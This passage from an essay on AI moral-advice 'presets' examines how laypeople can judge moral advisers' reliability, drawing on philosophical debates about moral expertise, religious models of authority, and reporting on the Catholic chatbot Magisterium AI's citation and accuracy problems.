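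Landes and colleagues' criticism of authority machines applies almost exactly to presets. They discuss proposed advisers that work from a value framework the user chose beforehand, and argue that such an adviser helps only people whose values were right to begin with, because it never asks them to reconsider those values. Users may feel that their moral work ended when they configured the adviser, and if it stops working they will be no better as people than before, like a driver who has followed a navigation app for years and still can't find the way home. Landes and colleagues prefer a Socratic adviser, which asks for reasons, corrects factual mistakes and points out contradictions.

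The conclusion depends partly on what they want advisers for. They define moral enhancement as an improvement in people's motives, and they say that whether the user ends up doing the right thing is not the question at stake. But that matters a great deal to everyone the user deals with. The man deciding what to tell his sick mother may grow a great deal from a Socratic dialogue and still handle the conversation with her badly, and they can't have that conversation again.

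More reflection can also make the decision worse. In Sliwa's example, a girl suspects that her friends are bullying a classmate, and she asks for advice because she knows she is inclined to excuse them. If she treats the advice as just one more thing to consider, she may excuse them anyway. Sometimes people ask for advice so that they can stop deliberating. In the worked example, a user who reopens 20 of his 72 disagreements with the curator, choosing them by what he'd like to be true, can expect to do worse on about 14 of them.

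Landes and colleagues acknowledge that thinking is tiring, that people mostly want assistants that make life easier, and that a question like "are you sure you want to order steak?" can be a command. Whether a remark inspires or commands depends on how the listener takes it, which a designer can influence but not control. They also concede that users won't engage unless they think the adviser is worth listening to, so this approach still requires trust. A curator who doesn't give verdicts still chooses which questions the adviser asks and which considerations it never raises, and users who believe they are reaching their own conclusions may be less on guard than users who know they are taking orders. How often this happens would have to be tested in experiments on persuasion.

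A Socratic adviser is also no use for much of what presets do. Users would soon give up on a shopping assistant that opened a dialogue about every jar of gelatine. Knutzen's point about time suggests a different arrangement, since deferring at the moment of decision is often fine as long as the user returns to the question later. An assistant could follow the preset when it shops, record the rulings that affected its choices, and every few months show the user a handful of them with the curator's reasons, asking whether he still agrees and why. Many users would ignore the request.

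## How a layperson can tell a reliable moral adviser from an unreliable one

Enoch argues that people should defer to whoever is more likely to be right. His worked example includes success rates, but no real user has such figures. Someone choosing between two ethicists' presets sees the ethicists' names, their followings and a few sample answers, and has to guess from these whose judgment is better.

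The difficulty of identifying a reliable moral adviser is called the credentials problem, and the philosopher Michael Cholbi presents it as a dilemma. People who already know the right answers could pick out a good adviser but don't need one, while people who need one don't know enough to tell whether the advice they get is correct.

McGrath contrasts moral advice with weather forecasts. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she points out that anyone can check a weather app by going outside, or judge a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last, without knowing any meteorology or shoemaking. But suppose Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give opposite answers to a moral question. To decide who is more reliable, a listener has to use his own moral judgment, even though he sought an adviser because he didn't trust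 it.

Moral theories are also harder to test than scientific ones. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, notes that a scientific theory is tested by its predictions, so physicists can disagree about theory and still agree on what they observed. People who consult a moral expert are often unsure about the judgments they would have to test a moral theory against, such as whether a doctor may hasten a dying patient's death at her request.

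### Why agreement with the user is a poor test

The natural way to test an adviser is to ask questions one already has an answer to. Users do this when they ask a preset some familiar questions and keep it if the replies seem sensible.

Suppose a user faces 100 yes-or-no moral questions and is right about 60 of them. One adviser is right about 90, and her mistakes are unrelated to the user's. They are both right on 54 questions (0.6 × 0.9 = 54 percent) and both wrong on 4 (0.4 × 0.1 = 4 percent), so they agree on 58. Another adviser is a flatterer who agrees with the user 95 percent of the time, whether or not the user is right. The flatterer is right when he endorses a correct view (0.6 × 0.95 = 57 percent) or rejects a mistaken one (0.4 × 0.05 = 2 percent), which makes him right on 59 questions, one fewer than the user alone. A user who chooses the adviser who agrees with him more often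 will pick the flatterer.

A curator can flatter people without being dishonest. The curator might sincerely hold certain views and attract followers who enjoy hearing their own opinions put well. Each follower would then think the curator is nearly always right.

Agreement is weak evidence even when nobody is flattering anybody. If the user is right with probability u, the adviser is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability

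(1 − u) + a(2u − 1)

A user who is right 60 percent of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time in 58 percent of cases, and with one who is right 60 percent of the time in 52 percent. He would need hundreds of questions to notice the difference. A user who is right 90 percent of the time would agree with the same two advisers in 82 and 58 percent of cases. He could easily spot that gap, but he hardly needs an adviser. A user who is right only 40 percent of the time would agree with the better adviser less often than with the worse one, 42 percent against 48. Pierson and Gibert make this point in response to McGrath, arguing that people with poor moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share it, whereas people with no sense of direction can still find a good guide.

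Disagreements are more informative. The good adviser contradicts the 60-percent user 42 times and is right in 36 of those cases, while the flatterer contradicts him 5 times and is right in 2. If the user could find out afterwards who had been right, he would soon know which adviser was more reliable.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice can do when two apparent experts disagree about a subject the novice can't judge. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. He had mainly science, medicine and the courtroom in mind, and some of these sources are much more useful than others for judging a moral curator.

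Goldman thinks a novice can seldom assess an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises are "esoteric", meaning that people outside the field can't tell whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is a sign that the first knows more. Moral arguments are often easier to follow. Nearly anyone can follow the reasoning about the secondhand leather jacket, so a user who reads a curator's reasons can judge some of them for himself. He then doesn't have to defer on those points, and he learns something about the curator. It is harder to judge how a curator weighs reasons against each other. Two ethicists may agree that lying to a frightened patient spares her pain and also wrongs her, but disagree about which matters more.

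Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign of reliability, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses produce them too. They are weaker still now that any curator can have a language model draft a fluent answer to every objection. Studies in which people rate an AI's moral advice against an ethicist's likewise measure how convincing the advice is, not whether it is right.

A curator's interests are easier to investigate than his judgment, because finding out who pays him takes no moral judgment. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An ethicist who consults for a meat company deserves similar suspicion when she writes a preset about food. A curator without a sponsor may still depend on subscribers, which gives him a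 reason to flatter them. Even a curator with no conflict of interest may have bad judgment, and outsiders will struggle to detect a bias that a whole profession shares.

On Goldman's account, credentials show that established experts in a field were satisfied with the candidate's grasp of its basic methods and facts. A doctorate in ethics shows that someone can construct arguments and knows the literature, and the examination for clinical ethics consultants shows something similar for hospital work. But Singer and Korsgaard both have excellent credentials, and they disagree about basic moral questions. In science, a novice can trace experts' appraisals of one another back to people whose successes anyone could see, such as the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon, whereas moral appraisals lead back only to more moral judgments.

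### When several endorsements count as one

Endorsements from five ethicists may be no better evidence that a preset is safe than an endorsement from one, depending on how the five came to agree. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as he is.

He shows this with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence. When an expert X believes a hypothesis H, a listener should multiply his odds on H by

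P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the listener should multiply the odds again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If Y always copies X, both parts of this fraction are 1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if Y copies X only 80 percent of the time, provided Y is as likely to copy a mistake as a truth.

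Most endorsers are only partly independent of one another. Suppose a user starts with even odds on whether a preset's ruling about oysters is correct, and an ethicist who gets such questions right 80 percent of the time endorses it. The ethicist is four times as likely to endorse the ruling if it is correct as if it is wrong (0.8/0.2 = 4), so the user should now be 80 percent confident. Four more endorsements from equally good and fully independent ethicists would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1.

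Suppose that the other four trained under the same teacher as the first. They learned the same theory and tend to overlook the same considerations, so each would agree with her 95 percent of the time when she is right and 85 percent of the time when she is wrong. If they don't influence one another in any other way, each of their endorsements multiplies the odds that she is right by about 1.12, and all five endorsements together leave the user 86 percent confident. An endorsement from one independent ethicist, added to the first, would have made him 94 percent confident.

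Users can't measure these probabilities, but they can ask how an endorser reached the view. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement with a first adds evidence if the second reached the view independently, or heard the first's reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed. An endorsement counts for more when it comes from someone who might well have objected, as when a Kantian approves a utilitarian's ruling on lying. It counts for still more if the endorser has publicly rejected some of the curator's other rulings. A long list of admirers from one department or movement is weak evidence that the curator is reliable.

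### Track records without an answer key

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. For example, only an expert can say today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a particular date in 2130, but on that date everyone there will know. Someone who repeatedly predicts such things correctly must have knowledge that others lack. Moral verdicts never become obvious on a fixed date in this way, so users have to rely on substitutes for a track record.

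McGrath proposes that if a person has often disagreed with a friend about moral issues and has usually come round to the friend's view after more reflection or experience, she has some reason to trust the friend on issues that still divide them. This test uses the friend's record in past disagreements and treats the person's later judgment as correct. It exposes a flatterer, who disagrees with the user too rarely to build much of a record. But it doesn't expose a curator who is persuasive and wrong, especially if the user has spent the intervening year taking advice from that curator's preset. A change of mind is better evidence when something other than the adviser caused it. If the son from the earlier example thought his ethicist too permissive about silence, changing his mind after seeing how his mother took the news would be better evidence than changing it after reading the ethicist's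 next book.

A layperson can also judge advice partly by its effects. McGrath mentions that unrest in a society is evidence of injustice, and the same idea works on a smaller scale. If people who follow a curator's rules about honesty keep ending up estranged from their families, the rules are probably missing something. This evidence is rough, because doing the right thing can harm the person who does it. An employee who follows advice to report fraud may lose his job, and a year later it could look as if advice to keep quiet would have been better.

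Schools of thought have longer track records. Jeremy Bentham was early to argue that animals' suffering matters, and John Stuart Mill was early to argue for women's rights. Both were utilitarians, and McGrath concedes that this counts in favor of their view, though a fair comparison would also score Kantians and others. But such scoring assumes that present moral opinion is correct. It would also give a utilitarian curator credit for Bentham's judgment, which the curator may lack.

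The most practical way for a layperson to judge a moral adviser is to check the adviser's factual claims. For example, researchers can test an ethicist's claim that patients usually cope better when they know the truth. Factual accuracy doesn't prove good moral judgment, but a curator who often gets facts wrong will give bad rulings even from sound principles.

### The dispute over moral philosophers

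For part of the twentieth century, many leading moral philosophers, who seem the obvious people to write presets, denied that giving moral advice was their job. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. A. J. Ayer thought it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue, because on his theory moral judgments express attitudes and can't be true or false. Singer challenged this consensus in his 1972 article "Moral Experts", as he recounts in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015). He argued that philosophers' training helps them understand moral concepts and the logic of moral argument, and that this understanding protects them from serious confusions.

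Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends Singer's position. He lists four advantages that Singer later claimed for philosophers: they are better at assessing arguments, understand moral concepts more clearly, know the main moral theories, and have more time to think. Lohmar then argues from an uncontroversial example. A woman deciding how much to give to charity gathers facts, considers similar cases, looks for bias in her own thinking and talks to people she respects, because she expects her future self to judge better than she does now. If she also had several free hours a week, the whole literature on charity, the training to evaluate it, and colleagues who attacked her drafts, she would be a moral philosopher. Lohmar concludes that if each step made her more reliable, philosophers are more reliable than the average person.

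McGrath isn't convinced by criteria like Singer's. An undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet them, and professors who meet them perfectly disagree with the person in the next office. The arithmetic supports her. If philosophers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so a philosopher picked at random is no better on that question than a coin. Pierson and Gibert add that the profession rewards novel arguments, including novel objections to views that nearly everyone holds, so its incentives don't point straight at the truth. (Disagreement is awkward for the user too. Sherman, discussing McGrath's work, observes that if people who seem equally trustworthy think one's moral views are mistaken, it becomes hard to regard those views as justified at all.)

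Lohmar could reply that philosophers may do better than the public even on questions that divide philosophers, if the public does worse than chance. But he grants that an expert must also be reliable in absolute terms, since someone slightly worse than chance could still do better than a badly biased public. He thinks ordinary people do at least somewhat better than chance on moral questions, so anyone who does significantly better than them probably qualifies as an expert. That seems fair for moral questions in general, but it is less reassuring for the disputed ones that presets often have to settle.

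David Archard objected that modern moral philosophers have no superior source of moral knowledge, because they anchor their theories in common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. He also thought that even if only philosophers can develop those precepts fully, the values of autonomy and democracy give them reason not to want other people to defer to them. Gordon (2014) rejects the argument from common sense in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*.

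Singer's lecture suggests why some people may reason better about morality than others, even if everyone starts from common sense. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most don't condemn those who fail to save a child abroad at a similar cost. Philosophers noticed that these two common-sense beliefs appear to conflict. But Singer acknowledges that exposing the conflict only gives people a choice, and someone could resolve it by deciding that letting the child in the pond drown is acceptable. Skill in argument doesn't determine which belief to give up, so a curator who makes that choice in a preset is relying on something other than the skill that earned their doctorate.

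Most philosophers agree with Singer, though they have a stake in the answer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training helps people acquire it, although they differ about what it consists of.

### Four abilities under one name

Some of the dispute arises because "moral expert" can mean several things. Cholbi reports that the philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes people who judge moral cases well, people who act well and people who analyse morality well. These abilities need not go together, just as one person may speak a language fluently, another may know its grammar and a third may write fine poetry in it. For curators, it helps to add a fourth kind of expertise, knowledge of a tradition such as Jewish law.

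People can check a curator's skill in argument, knowledge of a tradition and conduct without settling who is right about morality. Singer notes that teachers don't grade ethics essays by whether they agree with them. Scholars of Jewish law can compare a curator's text with its sources, and their agreement is good evidence even if they all trained together, because the question is what their tradition teaches. Colleagues can see how the curator behaves. There is no comparable way to check whether the curator's moral verdicts are sound, so people are tempted to infer this from the other qualities. A man who wants to know whether he should be eating meat has to rely on that inference, whereas the woman with the Sabbath constitution can avoid it because she needs to know only what her tradition teaches.

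Jones and Schroeter (2012) argue in *Moral expertise* that moral expertise typically has several strands and is limited to particular domains. Cholbi likewise allows that someone could give sound advice about war or corporate accounting and ordinary advice about everything else. Few curators will have earned trust in everything a general preset covers.

Cholbi separates having moral knowledge from being someone whose word others are justified in taking. An expert who can't appeal to principles leaves listeners unsure how much confidence to place in her advice. Howell's Ursula, who reliably does the right thing but can explain very little, might be a superb judge. People who have known her for years might do well to follow her, but a stranger downloading her preset would have no basis for judging whether to trust it.

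### How philosophers do when tested

Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* describes the claim that philosophical training makes people's moral intuitions more reliable, much as training improves the judgments of mathematicians and physicists. If so, irrelevant details should affect philosophers less than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 on more than 300 professional philosophers, along with other academics and people outside universities. Participants judged sets of similar scenarios, including ones in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by killing one person, either by flipping a switch or by pushing them. The order of the scenarios shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards.

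In 2015 the same researchers also varied the wording, describing identical outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were again no less susceptible than other academics. Making participants pause and consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who reported expertise on the issue did no better.

Later work is slightly more favorable to philosophers. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five biases and found that some affected expert ethicists too, but that the ethicists had a small advantage over laypeople in some cases. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of research on people in general, finds some evidence that irrelevant factors sway moral judgment, but says it isn't strong because the data are limited and the methods have problems. Philosophers may also be no worse than other specialists. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from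 Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts in general are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices.

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed nearly 600 professors in five American states about their moral views and conduct. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the non-philosophers, a difference that could be due to chance. Pierson and Gibert mention a similar pattern for charity, which ethicists are more likely to recommend but no more likely to practise. When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most issues. The exception was eating meat,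 which the ethicists disapproved of more and reported doing less.

These findings are less damaging to a curator than they look. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog defends ethicists' expertise while accepting that they are no more ethical than anyone else. McGrath compares them to doctors who smoke outside the hospital, whose smoking doesn't make anyone doubt their medical knowledge. An AI using the preset may even follow the curator's principles more consistently than the curator does. Conduct does bear on whether people can live by those principles. If nobody manages to follow a rule, including the person who wrote it, the rule may demand too much.

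None of these experiments and surveys scored philosophers' verdicts for correctness, because there is no agreed set of right answers. The experiments recorded responses to short invented cases, whereas a curator can spend months on a preset and show drafts to critics. The participants were mostly academics, so the results provide little evidence about clerics or influencers.

A curator could at least show how steady his judgment is by answering the same 50 cases twice, some months apart and in a different order, and publishing both sets of answers. If he contradicted himself on 10 cases, one of his two answers to each must be wrong, so his average score over the two rounds could be at most 45 out of 50. Perfect consistency would prove much less, since he might have given the same wrong answers both times.

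## How religious authority is granted, and whether it passes to software

Religious communities had to decide who was qualified to give moral guidance long before AI value presets existed. A pregnant Catholic who wonders whether she has to fast doesn't need to work out which of two theologians has better judgment, because her Church has already decided who may answer and how far the answer binds her. Some religious presets are built on documents that such authorities produce, and users may assume that the presets have the same authority. Whether they do depends on what gives a bishop, a jurist or a rabbi authority.

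### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought authority is legitimate only if it serves the people subject to it. By his test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person has legitimate authority over others if they would do better at acting on the reasons that already apply to them by following her directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Raz's model was an arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours ask her to settle a dispute about a fence. She should rely on considerations that already apply to them, such as the deeds and the cost, and her ruling then replaces those considerations. A neighbour who still weighs the ruling against his own conviction that the fence is his hasn't really accepted arbitration.

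The test applies person by person and subject by subject, so an accountant may have authority over a client about tax but not about friendship. Raz later added that someone has authority only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself.

Stephen Darwall, another philosopher, objected that good results aren't enough to establish authority. If a man would eat better by following the advice of the retired dietitian next door, he would be wise to follow it, but she has no right to order him to, and he doesn't wrong her by ignoring it. On Darwall's view, authority includes the standing to make demands and hold people to them. The objection may not matter to someone who only wants good rulings from a preset. It matters more to a believer who thinks she owes her bishop obedience, because even a very accurate prediction of what he would say is not an instruction from him.

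In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief. She argues that people may take a belief on someone's authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out themselves. In another version of the test, they judge whether the belief would better survive their own careful reflection. Zagzebski applies this version to communities, including religious ones. Members may believe what "we" believe if they judge that the result will survive their reflection better than anything they would reach independently of the community.

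Zagzebski keeps Raz's idea that the authority's view replaces one's own reasons, and critics attack this idea. Jennifer Lackey argues that someone who has set her own reasons aside has no way to recognise an outrageous claim. Zagzebski can answer that conscientious judgment never stops, so a shocking claim may lead the believer to withdraw her trust. But that works only if she still holds some moral views she didn't get from the authority. A preset that covers only food leaves her plenty of them, while one that covers her whole life might not. Someone who learned to reflect inside a closed sect may also still accept the sect's teachings after reflecting on them.

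### Catholic grades of teaching

The Catholic Church grants authority from the top down. The pope appoints nearly all bishops, and each bishop teaches with authority on faith and morals in his own diocese. Ang (2025), in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, explains that this teaching has grades and that Catholics owe each a different response. The highest grade is doctrine that a pope or a council of bishops has solemnly defined, which the Church regards as infallible. Much ordinary teaching ranks lower and calls for "a religious submission of the intellect and will" but not for an act of faith. Practical judgments, rules of discipline and permissions rank lower still.

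The grade isn't always obvious. It depends on the kind of document, how often the Church has repeated the doctrine, and how it has phrased it. The Second Vatican Council issued solemn documents that weren't meant to define doctrine, and, as Ang points out, a pope could in principle define one at a press conference on an aeroplane. A Catholic who learns only that "the Church teaches" something therefore doesn't know how firmly she is supposed to hold it.

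For books, the Church has a separate procedure somewhat like certifying a preset. A censor, usually a theologian chosen by the bishop, compares the manuscript with Church teaching. If he finds no error, he gives a *nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way"), and the bishop may then grant an *imprimatur* ("let it be printed"). Catechisms and religious textbooks for schools need a bishop's approval, while for most other religious books canon law only recommends it. Approval means that the book contains no doctrinal error, but the bishop may still disagree with its opinions. It covers only the text that the censor read, so a new edition or translation needs a new approval.

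Higher authorities also correct approved texts. In 1984 the archbishop of Newark withdrew his imprimatur from *Christ Among Us*, a popular introduction to Catholicism, after the Vatican objected to it. In 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, to call the death penalty inadmissible.

General teaching applies to every Catholic, but a decision about one person does not. If an authorized priest releases a woman from a fast, her sister still has to keep it.

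### Following a jurist

Sunni Islam has no pope and no ordination. A jurist's standing comes from the teachers who licensed him and the people who bring him their questions, though some governments also appoint official muftis, jurists who issue opinions. Ordinary believers practise *taqlid*, following a qualified jurist without examining his proofs, usually within one of four schools of law. The jurist's answer, a fatwa, may concern prayer, food, contracts, divorce or nearly anything else. It is an opinion and, unlike a judge's verdict, is not enforced.

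Twelver Shia Muslims, the largest Shia group, generally follow a single living jurist and are supposed to choose the most learned. Since they can't judge his learning themselves, their manuals allow them, for example, to rely on two upright experts who vouch for him, provided that no two equally qualified experts contradict them. This makes Goldman's advice about appraisals by other experts a rule and adds a provision for dissent. Most Shia jurists also forbid a believer to start following a jurist who has already died, however complete his books are. Starting to follow a preset made from a dead jurist's collected rulings would apparently break that rule.

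Islamic law is particularly useful on the problem of picking among rulings, which presets make worse. Jurists have long criticised people who search the schools of law for the easiest answer to each question. Many also forbid combining rulings within one act when no school would accept the result. In the standard example, a man washes for prayer, then cuts his hand and touches his wife. The Shafi'i school holds that touching her ends his ritual purity but bleeding doesn't. The Hanafi school holds the reverse. He follows the Shafi'i rule on bleeding and the Hanafi rule on touch, and prays without washing again. Both schools consider his prayer invalid, the Shafi'i because he touched his wife and the Hanafi because he bled.

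The ban isn't absolute. Some jurists allow combinations when there is a real need, and several modern states have drawn on more than one school to write their family laws. But the example is a good warning about marketplaces where users copy and mix constitutions, because each clause may come from a respected curator even though none of those curators would endorse the whole.

No one has the authority to correct all muftis, but a mufti may retract an opinion, and others may publish contrary ones. According to classical manuals on giving fatwas, a mufti who changes his mind should inform a questioner who hasn't yet acted on the old answer. A chatbot's operator could do the same only by keeping a record of who received which answer.

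A person may rely on a fatwa given to someone else if his situation is the same, but this can be hard to judge. According to a traditional report, a man asked Ibn Abbas, a companion of Muhammad, whether a murderer can repent. Ibn Abbas said no, which surprised his students because he usually taught that a murderer can. He explained that the man had looked angry and seemed to be planning a killing. The students followed the man and found that Ibn Abbas was right.

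### Asking one's own rabbi

A rabbi's ordination shows that a teacher or a seminary found him competent to answer questions of Jewish law, which can concern the kitchen, a business contract or the treatment of a dying parent. A congregation may then hire him, but individuals also choose whom to ask. The Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law, advises people to appoint a teacher for themselves to avoid doubt. Orthodox Judaism has no worldwide authority that settles these questions. Conservative Judaism has a law committee, which sometimes approves several incompatible opinions and leaves each local rabbi to choose among them.

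A second rabbi may overturn a ruling if the first overlooked something clear in the sources, but generally not just because he would have weighed the considerations differently. Under a Talmudic rule, someone whose rabbi has forbidden a thing should not ask another rabbi who may permit it. Later authorities allowed a second question as long as the person discloses the first answer. There is no such custom for chatbots, so a user can put one question to five presets in a minute, or rephrase it until the answer changes, and the replies won't take the earlier answers into account unless he mentions them.

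Rabbis have published their answers for more than a thousand years, and other rabbis use them as precedents. Readers aren't supposed to apply these answers to themselves without asking a rabbi. Suppose a rabbi tells a woman with diabetes, after speaking to her doctor, to eat small amounts on Yom Kippur, a yearly fast. Her brother also has diabetes, but he takes a different drug and his blood sugar is stable. He can learn from the ruling that illness can justify eating, but not whether his own illness does.

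### Magisterium AI and the authority in its name

"Magisterium" is the Catholic Church's word for its teaching authority, but a private company, Longbeard, owns Magisterium AI. Its founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, is a Canadian who once worked for the Archdiocese of Toronto. Catholic Stand's *"Magisterium" is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* reports that the Vatican has not formally approved the product. It also quotes Sanders's disclaimer that "the AI is not the Magisterium." He compares it to a law library, which nobody mistakes for a judge. The comparison is imperfect because Magisterium AI writes answers on request and a law library does not.

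Longbeard has clergy as advisers. Philip Larrey, a priest who teaches philosophy in Rome, chaired its product advisory board when Religion News Service covered the launch in 2023. David Nazar, the Jesuit rector of the Pontifical Oriental Institute, chaired a scholarly committee, according to Crux's *New ‘Magisterium AI’ adds ecclesial twist to artificial intelligence*. Their help is a reason to expect Longbeard to choose documents competently. But a priest on a company's board isn't exercising his Church's authority when he recommends the company's product.

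An imprimatur would be hard to apply to such a product. A bishop could approve the documents in the library, and many already have approval, but the chatbot's answers are new compositions that no censor has read. If even a translation needs fresh approval, it is hard to see how one approval could cover answers that don't exist yet.

The library grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025, by the company's figures in Ang, and to more than 32,000 by June 2026, according to ThePrint's *New AI platform for Catholics will answer spiritual questions, offer readings* (2026). It includes works by theologians and saints as well as official teaching. One user told Longbeard that it should contain only official documents, without papal interviews or statements from Catholic associations. Ang disagrees because the Church has never ruled on many of the questions people ask, such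 as what "fire" means in a verse of Matthew. That is a good reason to include theologians, as long as the answers make clear when they draw on a theologian rather than official teaching.

By April 2025, about 510,000 people had used the service and sent it about 2.06 million prompts, an average of four each. That looks more like occasional reference than steady moral guidance, though some people may have used it heavily. Only 353 people had paid accounts. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) reported the company's claim of up to 100,000 users a month.

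The library is built on general models from Google and OpenAI, according to Forbes' *This Startup Is Building ChatGPT For Catholics*. Answers draw on the Catholic documents, but the way those documents are summarised is affected by the model's default values, which the curator didn't choose.

### Citations and their limits

Magisterium AI links to its sources, so users can check what an answer is based on, which few could do after a conversation with a priest. *Catholic chat bot* (Catholic News Service, 2024) reports that Sanders demonstrated this at a 2024 forum in Rome with an answer about Islam that cited six Church documents.

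Ang, who teaches at a pontifical university in Rome, tested Magisterium AI in early 2025 with three hard questions. One concerned fifteenth-century popes who had allowed abbots to ordain clergy, although canon law reserves ordination to bishops. Magisterium AI's answer, that the exceptions served the needs of monasteries, was plausible, but its only citation was the Code of Canon Law, which doesn't support the historical claim. ChatGPT's answer was worse, because it described an ordination by such an abbot as invalid, which the Church has never said of these cases. Ang judged Magisterium AI favourably overall. He had access to Longbeard's confidential investor presentation and thanks Sanders for comments on his work, so he wasn't a hostile examiner. Three questions are also too few to establish much about accuracy.

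He also found that users can't reliably control which documents the system uses. In May 2025 he asked about blessings and told it to disregard *Fiducia Supplicans*, the Vatican's 2023 declaration permitting some blessings of same-sex couples. It cited the declaration anyway. The system had made roughly the opposite mistake in April 2024, when Catholic News Service reported on it. Asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, the system answered "no" despite the declaration. When asked about the risks of such answers, Sanders said that a user who finds an answer imperfect should talk to a human being. But a user who doesn't know about the declaration has no reason to doubt the answer.

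A larger library makes it harder to decide which document should prevail. Ang proposes that the system give priority to recent documents and to authoritative ones, and that it avoid wording that has aged badly. Soon after the 2023 launch, a user complained that the system had explained the ban on women priests by citing a medieval claim that women are in a "state of subjection". By 2025 Longbeard had fixed that answer, and the system cited modern documents instead. Its developers would still have to decide what the system should do when Ang's three priorities conflict. For example, a recent article in a theology journal may have much less authority than a thirteenth-century treatise.

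### The answer about women deacons

In November 2025, Phyllis Zagano (2025) asked Magisterium AI three times what the Church teaches about women deacons. Deacons are ordained ministers who rank below priests. She describes the exchange in her Religion News Service commentary, *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*. The system replied that "the Church definitively teaches that women cannot be ordained deacons", relying partly on two recent articles from a conservative academic journal. Zagano objected that the Church was still discussing the question, and that papal statements against women priests don't extend to deacons.

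Zagano is a party to this dispute. Zeale describes her as an advocate of women's ordination who served on the commission Pope Francis set up in 2016 to study women deacons. Some of her other complaints concern questions scholars disagree on, such as whether the early Church ordained women in the full sense.

She seems to have been right on the main point. According to Catholic Review, the Vatican announced two weeks later that a more recent commission had voted against ordaining women as deacons, but had also referred the issue for more study and said that the final decision belonged to the magisterium. The chatbot had correctly reported the Church's practice and prevailing view but had overstated how authoritative that view was. "Definitively" has a technical meaning here, since Catholics must hold a definitive teaching firmly. A woman who wanted to argue for change in her parish could read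 the answer and conclude that her Church had forbidden her to.

Zagano also suggests that the programmers look for documents they like and ignore the rest. She doesn't show this, and she found that the system presented Church teaching accurately on several other contested subjects, including homosexuality. Software that searches for similar wording could easily pick two articles that discuss the exact question over a Vatican document that mentions it in passing, and the effect on the user would be the same as if the programmers had selected the articles deliberately.

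Longbeard doesn't seem to have answered her publicly. Eight days before her commentary appeared, Sanders had replied to a different critic, the philosopher Lily Abadal, who had warned against using Catholic AI to teach the faith. In that letter, *In Defense of Catholic AI*, Sanders (2025) argued that most people online are choosing between Magisterium AI and a secular chatbot, and seldom between Magisterium AI and a priest. He added that human teachers make mistakes too, and that his system's fidelity to Church teaching "far exceeds" that of the average layperson and even of many clergy.

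He is probably right about what most users would do otherwise. The claim about fidelity may also be true, but the letter contains no measurements. The comparison with human teachers leaves out that everyone who relies on one system gets the same mistakes, whereas twenty parish teachers would probably make several different mistakes about the Trinity. Zagano got the same wrong answer three times from a service that works in dozens of languages.

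In *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*, a Crux interview by Shiner (2026), Sanders said that the Vatican should work on a way to judge how faithful AI models are to Church teaching. He thought that its new commission on artificial intelligence, which Pope Leo XIV approved in May 2026, could help establish an authoritative benchmark. The technology company Gloo has a Christian benchmark, but no church gave it authority over doctrine. Sanders's proposal suggests that, as of November 2026, nobody with the Church's authority was vetting such systems. He also said that "whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say". He was warning the Church about secular companies, but the remark applies just as well to Longbeard, a longtime sponsor of Crux.

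### From librarian to companion

Sanders built Magisterium AI for research, but within three weeks of the launch, users were asking it about their own moral lives. Forbes reports that this prompted him to plan a separate model called Ephrem, due in 2027, which he describes as putting a saint in your pocket. Ephrem is supposed to find the teachings and saints relevant to a user's situation, then suggest prayers, readings and habits.

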